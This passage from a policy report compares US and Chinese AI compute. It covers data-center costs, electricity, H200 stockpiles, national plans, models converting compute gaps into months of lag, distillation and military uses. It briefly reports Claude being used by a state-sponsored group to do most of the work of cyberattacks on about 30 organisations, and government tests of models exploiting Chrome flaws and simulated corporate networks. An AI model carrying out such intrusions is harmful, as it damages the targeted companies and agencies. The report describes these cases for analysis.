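These costs are estimates, however, and Epoch seems to have based them mainly on power capacity, since every site in the table works out at about $38 million per megawatt. Land, labor and construction may well be cheaper in Inner Mongolia than in Tennessee. Huawei also gets its own chips at the cost of making them, without the profit margin that SpaceXAI pays Nvidia.

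Chip prices provide a separate check. An Nvidia B300 at $40,000 provides about 2.5 H100e, and Huawei was quoting about $37,000 in September for an Ascend 950DT, which provides about 0.51:

B300: $40,000 ÷ 2.5 = $16,000 per H100e

950DT: $37,000 ÷ 0.51 ≈ $73,000 per H100e

On this measure, Chinese customers pay more than four times as much for the same amount of 8-bit computing. An H200 on the unofficial market costs even more, about $111,000 per H100e including its share of the server. The estimate that whole sites cost two and a half times as much may therefore be too low for a Chinese company that must buy chips at current prices.

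### Electricity

Of the inputs to AI, China has its clearest lead in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Goldman Sachs estimates that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centers are expected to need (cited in Fortune, 2026).

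A Chinese rival to Colossus 2 with chips as inefficient as those at Ulanqab would need about 2.6 GW of IT power, less than 1% of the capacity China plans to add in an average year. Two-thirds of the new capacity is expected to be renewable, and wind and solar farms usually produce well below their maximum, but the national supply would still be more than enough.

American builders have more trouble getting electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI.

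So far, these delays have not stopped the largest American sites. At Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Epoch AI's timeline shows land clearing in February 2025 and 946 MW of IT power less than 16 months later. Huawei cleared the land at Horinger in October 2023 and had 170 MW running after 34 months. xAI started with an existing building, so this isn't a fair comparison of construction speed. But Colossus 2 shows that a company can build a very large site quickly in a country with a strained grid if it has the chips and is willing to generate its own power.

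Something other than electricity may have delayed one building at Horinger. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't start operating until May 2026. A shortage of chips, a lack of customers or late equipment could explain the 15-month gap, and satellite images can't show which.

Cheap electricity also offsets inefficient chips only in part. Data centers in Inner Mongolia can buy green power for about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Suppose Horinger draws the equivalent of its full IT power all year. (Its computers would usually draw less, but cooling would add roughly the same amount back.) The annual bill for each H100e would be:

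2.1 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $920

Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW for the same compute, so its electricity bill would be higher only if its power cost more than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia's low price is therefore an advantage only over American sites where electricity costs more than that.

The electricity bill is also small compared with the cost of the hardware. Free electricity would save Huawei about $4,600 per H100e over five years, but its buildings and equipment cost an estimated $47,000 more per H100e than those at Colossus 2. Abundant power lets a Chinese owner make up for slow chips by installing more of them, but only if the extra chips can be manufactured.

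### The H200s in Hong Kong

By November 2026, Beijing was limiting China's imports of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than Washington was. When President Trump decided to license H200 sales in December 2025, the main question had seemed to be how many chips Nvidia would be allowed to sell. According to AsiaOne, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that the Chinese government had not approved large imports to the mainland.

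The H200 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, so these chips are worth 600,000 H100e:

| Compared with | Compute (H100e) | The 600,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China's largest known site | 123,000 | 490% |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 68% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, fifth in the world | 769,000 | 78% |
| Colossus 2, first in the world | 1,475,000 | 41% |

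Ulanqab is 646,000 H100e short of fifth place in the world. If its owner could install all the chips from Hong Kong there, they would close 93% of that gap, leaving a difference well within the error of the estimates. They would also close 44% of the gap to Colossus 2. By this simple calculation, China's own choices now account for most of the gap keeping it out of the top five, but less than half of its distance from first place.

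Letting the chips in would probably lead to several sites of roughly Ulanqab's size, not a single huge one. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and an equal division would give each of them 60,000 chips, about half of what Ulanqab has. Tencent might build a site a little larger than Ulanqab if it put its whole allowance of 150,000 in one place. A single site for all 600,000 would need almost 900 MW of IT power, assuming the efficiency of older Nvidia chips in Malaysia, while Ulanqab has 221 MW.

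The effect on China's total compute would be more certain. China had around 2 million H100e in March, so its total would grow by about 30%. If nothing else changed, the United States would have about 5.6 times as much compute as China, down from about 7.2 times.

The figure of 600,000 is uncertain because neither government nor Nvidia has confirmed it. In mid-July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). If both accounts are right, nearly all of the stockpile arrived in less than four months. Beijing's refusal also can't explain why China had no leading site in earlier years, when the United States did not allow H200 sales to China.

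Beijing hasn't banned the chip completely. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 in recent months. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, but should use Chinese chips first for inference. This division makes technical sense, because Chinese chips lag furthest behind Nvidia's in training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

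Beijing has good reason to worry about depending on Nvidia. Washington changed its policy on selling the company's chips to China three times in 2025. Nvidia then stopped shipping the H200 to China, as its interim chief executive confirmed in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A company that had planned on regular deliveries would now be in trouble. Keeping Nvidia's chips scarce also gives Chinese programmers a reason to learn Huawei's software, which Huang fears.

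But the policy does little for Huawei's sales in the short term, because Huawei already can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Excluding a competitor mostly leaves those customers with less compute. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if it stopped supplying the country. Beijing is accepting less computing power now in the hope of a stronger domestic industry later.

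This weakens McGuire and Huang's shared premise that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips in very large numbers if Washington let them. The companies would want to, but their government may not allow it.

### Regional hubs

Beijing also steers data centers from the crowded east toward regions with cheap land and power, under a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) discusses the policy as a matter of national security. The current layout has eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones for planning computing and electricity together. Inner Mongolia is popular because data centers there can use outside air for cooling for almost ten months a year, and signals reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in the region.

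This could explain the lack of a very large site if it scattered chips that would otherwise be together, but the effect seems to be modest. The American lead is twelvefold for the largest site but only about 7.2-fold for total compute:

12 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.7

China's largest site thus holds a somewhat smaller share of its country's total than Colossus 2 does. If the shares were equal, China's largest site would have about 205,000 H100e instead of 123,000, or 1.7 times as many. Spreading data centers across the country can explain at most that difference, and other causes, such as the number of companies competing for chips, may explain part of it.

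The hubs may make large sites easier to build. Horinger and both Ulanqab sites are in Inner Mongolia, which has the space and electricity for much bigger sites. The policy is more of an obstacle when local governments each want their own data center, because chips spread across many cities, a few thousand in each, are less useful for training than the same total in one place.

### Plans for 2030

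Reports give very different sums for China's plans, partly because they describe different plans. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, was drafting a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a network of AI data centers. Under the draft, described in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. The money would be spent over five years, but the government wants to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028.

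The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has since published its own five-year plan, which gives a figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. This figure shouldn't be added to the earlier one or read as an update of it, because it covers more than the earlier budget did. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) summarizes the ministry's plan without mentioning the 80% requirement, which therefore rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources and could still change.

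If the draft goes ahead, $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100e at Horinger's unit cost, or 9.2 million at Colossus 2's. Requiring Chinese chips could therefore reduce the network's potential compute by more than half, though the loss will shrink if Huawei's chips improve quickly. Supply is also a problem, because Huawei makes a little under one million H100e a year and Epoch doesn't expect much more in 2028. At that rate, 3.7 million would take about four years of Huawei's entire output. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also warns that limited Chinese chip production could make the 2028 date hard to meet.

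The spending averages $59 billion a year, which is large for a government program but less so for the AI industry. Anthropic is already spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year.

The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity. At the end of June 2026 the total was 2,185 exaflops, 177% more than a year earlier. If these are 16-bit figures, as the earlier national totals appear to be, they convert to:

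June 2026: (2,185 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

2030: (9,800 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9.9 million H100e

The first result is close to Epoch's estimate for China a few months earlier, which makes both more credible. The planning commission gave another official total of more than 2,450 exaflops at the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Adding 265 exaflops in one month would require about 268,000 H100e, or three months of Chinese chip production, so the two agencies probably count differently.

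The target is modest by American standards. It requires growth of about 40% a year, much slower than in the past year, and would leave the whole country with less than half the compute that Nvidia is producing in 2026 alone. Most of that compute wouldn't be for training. *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (刘, 2026) reports that Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, expects inference to take up 85% of compute by 2030. The remaining 15% would be about 1.5 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 has today.

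The plans for individual sites are similarly limited. The ministry wants some clusters to have 100,000 or more AI chips. In June, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000. The cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads have announced a 100,000-chip cluster, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). A cluster with 100,000 of Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, would provide about 100,000 H100e, less than Ulanqab has now. A cluster would need almost 1.5 million 960DTs to match Colossus 2.

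DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs is large by Chinese standards. It would take half of Huawei's expected 2026 production of that chip and cost about $6 billion at September prices, several times DeepSeek's annual revenue. The company is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society, which may help it pay. But the order would provide only about as much compute as Horinger has today. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes the planned cluster as gigawatt-scale, but 160,000 chips would use less than 300 MW at the 1.8 kilowatts per chip implied by Epoch's projection for Horinger's next building. Filling a gigawatt would take about 560,000 chips, far more than Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

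## How far does more computing power produce better AI?

More computing power produces better AI, but a large advantage in compute has so far given American companies a lead of only months. The leading American companies have at least ten times as much compute as most of their Chinese competitors. By most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The lag is this short partly because Chinese companies can use American methods, chips and model outputs, though all three are now harder to get.

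### Four uses of compute

AI companies use their chips in four main ways, and a very large site is most valuable for the first.

| Use | What the chips do | Value of one large site |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Adjust a model's parameters, constantly exchanging results | High |
| Experiments | Test ideas on many smaller models | Low, except for the largest tests |
| Reinforcement learning and generated data | Produce and grade many trial answers, then train on the good ones | Low for producing answers, high for updating the model |
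| Serving users | Answer separate requests | Low |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own trial and error. Tech Buzz China explains that generating answers takes up most of the training time. Independent copies of the model can do this in different places, and the chips only need to synchronize when they update the model.

Final training runs also take up a small share of AI companies' research spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total research spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Those runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, generating data and unreleased models. A company could do much of this work at several smaller sites,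 so for most purposes its total compute matters more than the size of its largest machine.

Site size matters more as training runs grow. The table shows how long two runs would each take using a whole site without interruption at 30% of its theoretical 16-bit speed. Tech Buzz China estimated the size of the run for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is speculative.

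| Training run | Operations | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 days | 15 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 13 days |

China's largest known site is therefore big enough for the models that Chinese companies have been training. But a company relying on it would be at a serious disadvantage in a training run as large as the one for Grok 4, a model that is more than a year old.

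### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A simple model converts a gap in compute into a gap in time. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and that the follower has k times less. The follower is then where the leader was T years ago, when the leader also had k times less than it has now:

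g^T = k, so T = ln k ÷ ln g

CSIS cites estimates from early 2025 that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or 13.8-fold together. For a tenfold gap:

ln 10 ÷ ln 13.8 = 2.30 ÷ 2.62 ≈ 0.88 years, or 10.5 months

The hardware figure may be too high for 2026. Compute at the world's largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would make total growth 9.9-fold a year and the lag 12 months. There is no equally recent figure for algorithms, and faster algorithmic progress would shorten the lag.

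The result also depends on which gap is the right one:

| Comparison | Compute gap | Predicted lag at 13.8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| National totals, counting rented chips as Chinese | About 5.5 times | 8 months |
| National totals by location | 7.2 times | 9 months |
| Leading American company and typical Chinese competitor | 10 times | 10.5 months |
| Largest known sites | 12 times | 11 months |

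The third row is probably the most relevant, because companies rather than countries train models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

The model assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, that both put the same share of it into their best models, and that nothing except effective compute affects a model's quality. It also assumes that the follower has the leader's current algorithms. This last assumption makes a big difference. If Chinese companies had only the algorithms that American companies used when they had the same hardware, growth in hardware alone would determine the lag:

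ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years, or 18 months

A follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware therefore gains more than seven months from access to current methods. This is why a Chinese site can be two years behind the largest American one while Chinese models trail American models by much less.

### The measured lag

Most published estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag American ones measure how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Other estimates predict how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The two figures are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same speed.

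The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability from the results, so models that took different tests can be compared. The index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines chosen tests using fixed weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, used both indices to place Kimi K3. The blogger had to estimate Kimi K3's ECI score from early results.

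Governments run their own tests of AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with older American models on 70 tests of hacking skills, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

| Measure | Chinese models | Months behind |
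|---|---|---|
| ECI, from Epoch AI | Best models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AISI, from Import AI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking skills only | 4 to 7 |
| ECI, from scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend |
| Artificial Analysis, from scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 by trend |

The lowest estimates come from an index that gave 58% of its weight to short coding tasks and work by AI agents. Kimi K3 is especially strong in coding. It beat the best American models in a test of web page design, the kind of result that gave Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) its title. But the model did worse on advanced mathematics than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

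Kimi K3 was also weak on the hardest security tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

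Percentage gaps between scores are much less informative. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in the spring, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October. These figures don't show how long it would take to close the gap, and the Chrome test shows how much it can widen on hard tasks.

The projected gap is longer. According to scaling01's projection, a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos was announced in April 2026. The trends of Moonshot and Z.AI alone suggest a gap of nearly nine months. The same author estimates that the length of programming task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks almost three times as long.

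A lag measured in months can also fail to reflect a change in the capability gap between models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the best models had gained only 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. American companies had probably just made a large jump, which put their competitors further behind in points than a four-month lag would normally mean.

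The most recent results are worse for China. On December 8, the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. The gap grew partly because a new version of the index gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

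For most of 2026, then, the measured lag was shorter than the 10.5 months that a tenfold gap predicts. Running the formula backward shows how much of the gap Chinese companies had managed to offset:

4 months: 13.8^(4 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.4 times less effective compute

8 months: 13.8^(8 ÷ 12) ≈ 5.8 times less effective compute

Chinese companies performed as if they had between a sixth and two-fifths of the leaders' compute instead of a tenth. The formula also gives a lag of eight months when applied to the two countries' total compute, including rented chips. If Chinese companies had more access to compute than their spending suggests, that would be enough to explain the upper end of the range.

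### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The belief that computing power matters little comes largely from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. The $5.6 million reported for V3's final training run excluded earlier experiments, salaries, hardware purchases and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

The shares that Denain and Wu found give a rough idea of the missing research:

At MiniMax's 22.6%: $5.6 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million

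At OpenAI's 9.6%: $5.6 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million

These sums are still small for a leading model, but they are about four to ten times the published figure. DeepSeek also had a well-equipped parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. CSIS cites a report that by mid-2022 High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips available. Only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had as many.

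R1 was still an impressive result. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, counting those for V3, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1's ECI score falls between those of o1-mini, from September 2024, and the full o1, from that December, so DeepSeek was one to four months behind OpenAI with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 88 times as many operations as R1 and got almost the same score.

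Compute alone doesn't make a good model. But early 2025 was unusual because companies were still learning how to train models to reason through problems step by step, and a company that learned this quickly could overtake one that had spent far more on ordinary training. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most, and thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size. Once every company has the new method, the one with more compute has the advantage again.

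*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. The agencies claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Even if they are true, DeepSeek also made real technical advances. CSIS notes that researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results.

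### Efficiency and shared methods

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had good reason to look for ways to use less computing power. Language models use a lot of it on attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of a text to all the others, and the amount needed rises steeply as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. He thinks they found the method because they had less computing power, while American companies at first just used more chips.

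An efficiency gain like this narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If two companies both become ten times as efficient, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective compute. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

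Companies with more compute may even gain more from new methods. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs get bigger. Testing whether an idea works at large scale also takes a lot of compute. But a company with little compute may be more willing to take risks, because it has less to lose from a failed run. Epoch AI concludes that Chinese companies are unlikely to invent new methods much faster than American ones, and that the opposite is more likely. After all, OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods.

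A follower gains more from copying than from inventing, because the leader has already paid to find out what works. After OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, several competitors built their own within months, some with several times less compute. But even a company that learned a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

If copying saved Chinese companies most of their research, they would use a much larger share of their compute for final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and the compute used to train one of those is very uncertain. Copying helps, but it doesn't seem to have replaced much of the experimental work.

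Lower prices were the most visible benefit of Chinese efficiency, but that advantage has partly disappeared. In September, Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin said that Chinese models could handle around 75% of companies' engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. This is one comparison, and other Chinese models may be cheaper, but it is what one would expect if American companies had adopted the same efficiency improvements.

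### Distillation and rented chips

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, favors the follower. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and training that made those answers good, and the follower gets part of the benefit for much less. The only stronger models the leader can learn from are its own.

Epoch AI weakly estimates that distillation can make a company's compute go several times as far, but not ten times. For example, Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six in this case. The method's main weakness is that distilled models can fall well short of the original. DeepSeek's R1 got 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions right. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, one with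 32 billion parameters got 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do better on well-known tests than in general use. And distillation can't fully replace reinforcement learning, for which a company still needs its own compute.

The leaders can also limit distillation. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police it much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that Chinese models were about three to six months behind, and that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

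That estimate fits the model of lag quite well. At 13.8-fold annual growth, a lag of three to six months means having 1.9 to 3.7 times less effective compute, and a lag of nine months means having 7.2 times less. Losing distillation would therefore reduce Chinese companies' effective compute by a factor of two to four, close to the "several-fold" gain that Epoch AI estimated from different evidence.

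Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. One person told Reuters that GLM-5.5 missed its date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on rented chips could delay it until 2027.

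Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the American chip restrictions. It could, but it also makes part of China's progress dependent on American compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. They consider distillation especially important because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do a lot to stop it.

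Chinese companies also train models on rented chips. Parekh reports that the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centers outside China, and that they were vital for training Kimi K3. Kimi K3, the strongest recent example of a Chinese model catching up, is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies can do without American hardware.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers generally say that compute is their main disadvantage. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300s, more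 than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

By the formula, a 36-fold gap would mean a lag of 16 months, and a hundredfold gap would mean 21 months. The measured lag has been much shorter, so these comparisons may exaggerate the relevant gap, distillation and copying may have offset more of it than Epoch AI thinks, or both. The leaders also use much of their compute to serve customers, and they may have better unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one.

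Developers have reason to emphasize a shortage, because it can excuse a disappointing model and help win government support. But their companies' actions are consistent with what they say. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double if it loses its overseas chips, and Chinese companies have paid very high prices for smuggled and rented hardware.

The formula also gives a rough forecast for 2027. If all rentals stopped, Chinese access to compute would grow by about 30% that year, according to the Institute for Progress figures. If American compute grew 2.6-fold, as world AI compute did over one recent year, the ratio between the two would double. Each doubling of the gap adds:

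ln 2 ÷ ln 13.8 ≈ 0.26 years, or about 3 months

This would add to any effect from the crackdown on distillation. It is probably an upper estimate, since Washington can license some rentals and small ones need no license.

### When AI does the research

A lead in compute could grow if AI models do much of the work of improving AI. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. Those copies find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips and help the company build a better model for the next round of research. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

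AI's role in research seems to have changed faster than that. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from less than 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 working days' worth of work each day, up from 0.5. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research, because agents can spend a lot of time on experiments that lead nowhere.

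Such a lead could compound if, for example, AI-assisted research raised the leader's annual gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to sixfold, while the follower, with a tenth of the hardware, stayed at threefold and couldn't copy the new methods. The leader's effective compute would then grow 27.6-fold a year (4.6 × 6).

| | Gap in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 times | 10.5 months |
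| After one year | 20 times | 10.8 months |
| After two years | 40 times | 13.3 months |

The gap between the leader and the follower doubles in the first year, but the lag in months hardly changes because the leader advances so much further each month. The follower can therefore fall further behind even if the lag stays steady, and policymakers who track only the number of months could miss this.

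The example's weakest assumption is that the follower can't copy the leader. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors can learn something about how a model was built once it is released. Chinese companies also use AI for research. Kimi K3 matched the best American models at writing efficient low-level programs for AI chips, and such programs make experiments faster and cheaper. But AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so a company short of compute would benefit less from an equally good model. How much the lead compounds will depend largely on how well American companies keep their methods secret and how long they use new models internally before selling access to them.

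### Adoption and open models

Getting AI into wide use is a separate contest, and China is stronger in it. Many companies don't need the best model, and a lag of six months matters little for sorting documents or answering routine questions. Chinese companies also release many of their best models openly. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The newsletter Interconnects argues that Chinese economic officials want wide adoption first and profits later, as they did with cars and solar panels.

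Fewer chips limit this strategy as well, because every answer takes compute. Tech Buzz China estimated how much text DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process, in tokens per day:

| | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Capacity with mostly V4 Flash, the smaller model | 11 to 17 trillion |
| Capacity with only V4 Pro, the larger model | 3.1 to 4.8 trillion |
| Estimated demand from paying customers | 3 to 10 trillion |

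DeepSeek could serve all these customers with its smaller model, but perhaps not with its larger, better one. A company with few chips may therefore have to offer most users a weaker model than its best. Agents make the problem worse because they can use far more tokens on one task than a person uses in a conversation.

Open release partly eases this shortage because other companies can host the model. But much of the revenue then goes to those companies, and the developer needs revenue to pay for its next model. Open release is also a business decision that companies can reverse. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was already moving toward keeping more of its models closed.

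## Does withholding compute make the rivalry safer?

Withholding compute makes the rivalry safer if it slows China's military more than it worsens relations, and if American developers use the time they gain. There is little public evidence that it has slowed the military, and American developers have so far given up only weeks of their several-month lead. The restrictions haven't stopped the two governments from talking, but the talks have produced very little.

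### Military and intelligence uses

BIS justified its first chip restrictions in October 2022 mainly on military grounds. It said China could use advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar case in November 2026, calling the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in cyberattacks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

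The documented cases mostly involve little computing power. In November 2024, Reuters described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Its developers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Llama, the open model from the American company Meta. It had 13 billion parameters, which take up two bytes each at 16 bits:

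13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 GB

A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one chip could run it. The chip purchases that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes were similarly small.

Other military systems need even less. A drone that recognizes targets has to carry its own small, light processor, so it runs a small model. Simulations of nuclear weapons need 64-bit arithmetic, for which China has its LineShine supercomputer.

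Chinese hackers have also used American compute directly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Chip restrictions don't prevent this kind of attack, because the hackers needed only Claude accounts.

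Compute matters more for very large-scale work, such as reading millions of intercepted messages or running thousands of hacking agents at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country with ten times the compute can deploy ten times as many. But a government that is short of chips can give its military first claim on them. One percent of the 2 million H100e that China had in March would be 20,000, enough to run thousands of copies of a model like ChatBIT. A shortage would therefore affect Chinese companies long before it affected the armed forces. The restrictions probably slow the military mostly by holding back the commercial models it adapts.

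### When a lead makes caution possible

A wide lead could also give the leader time for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

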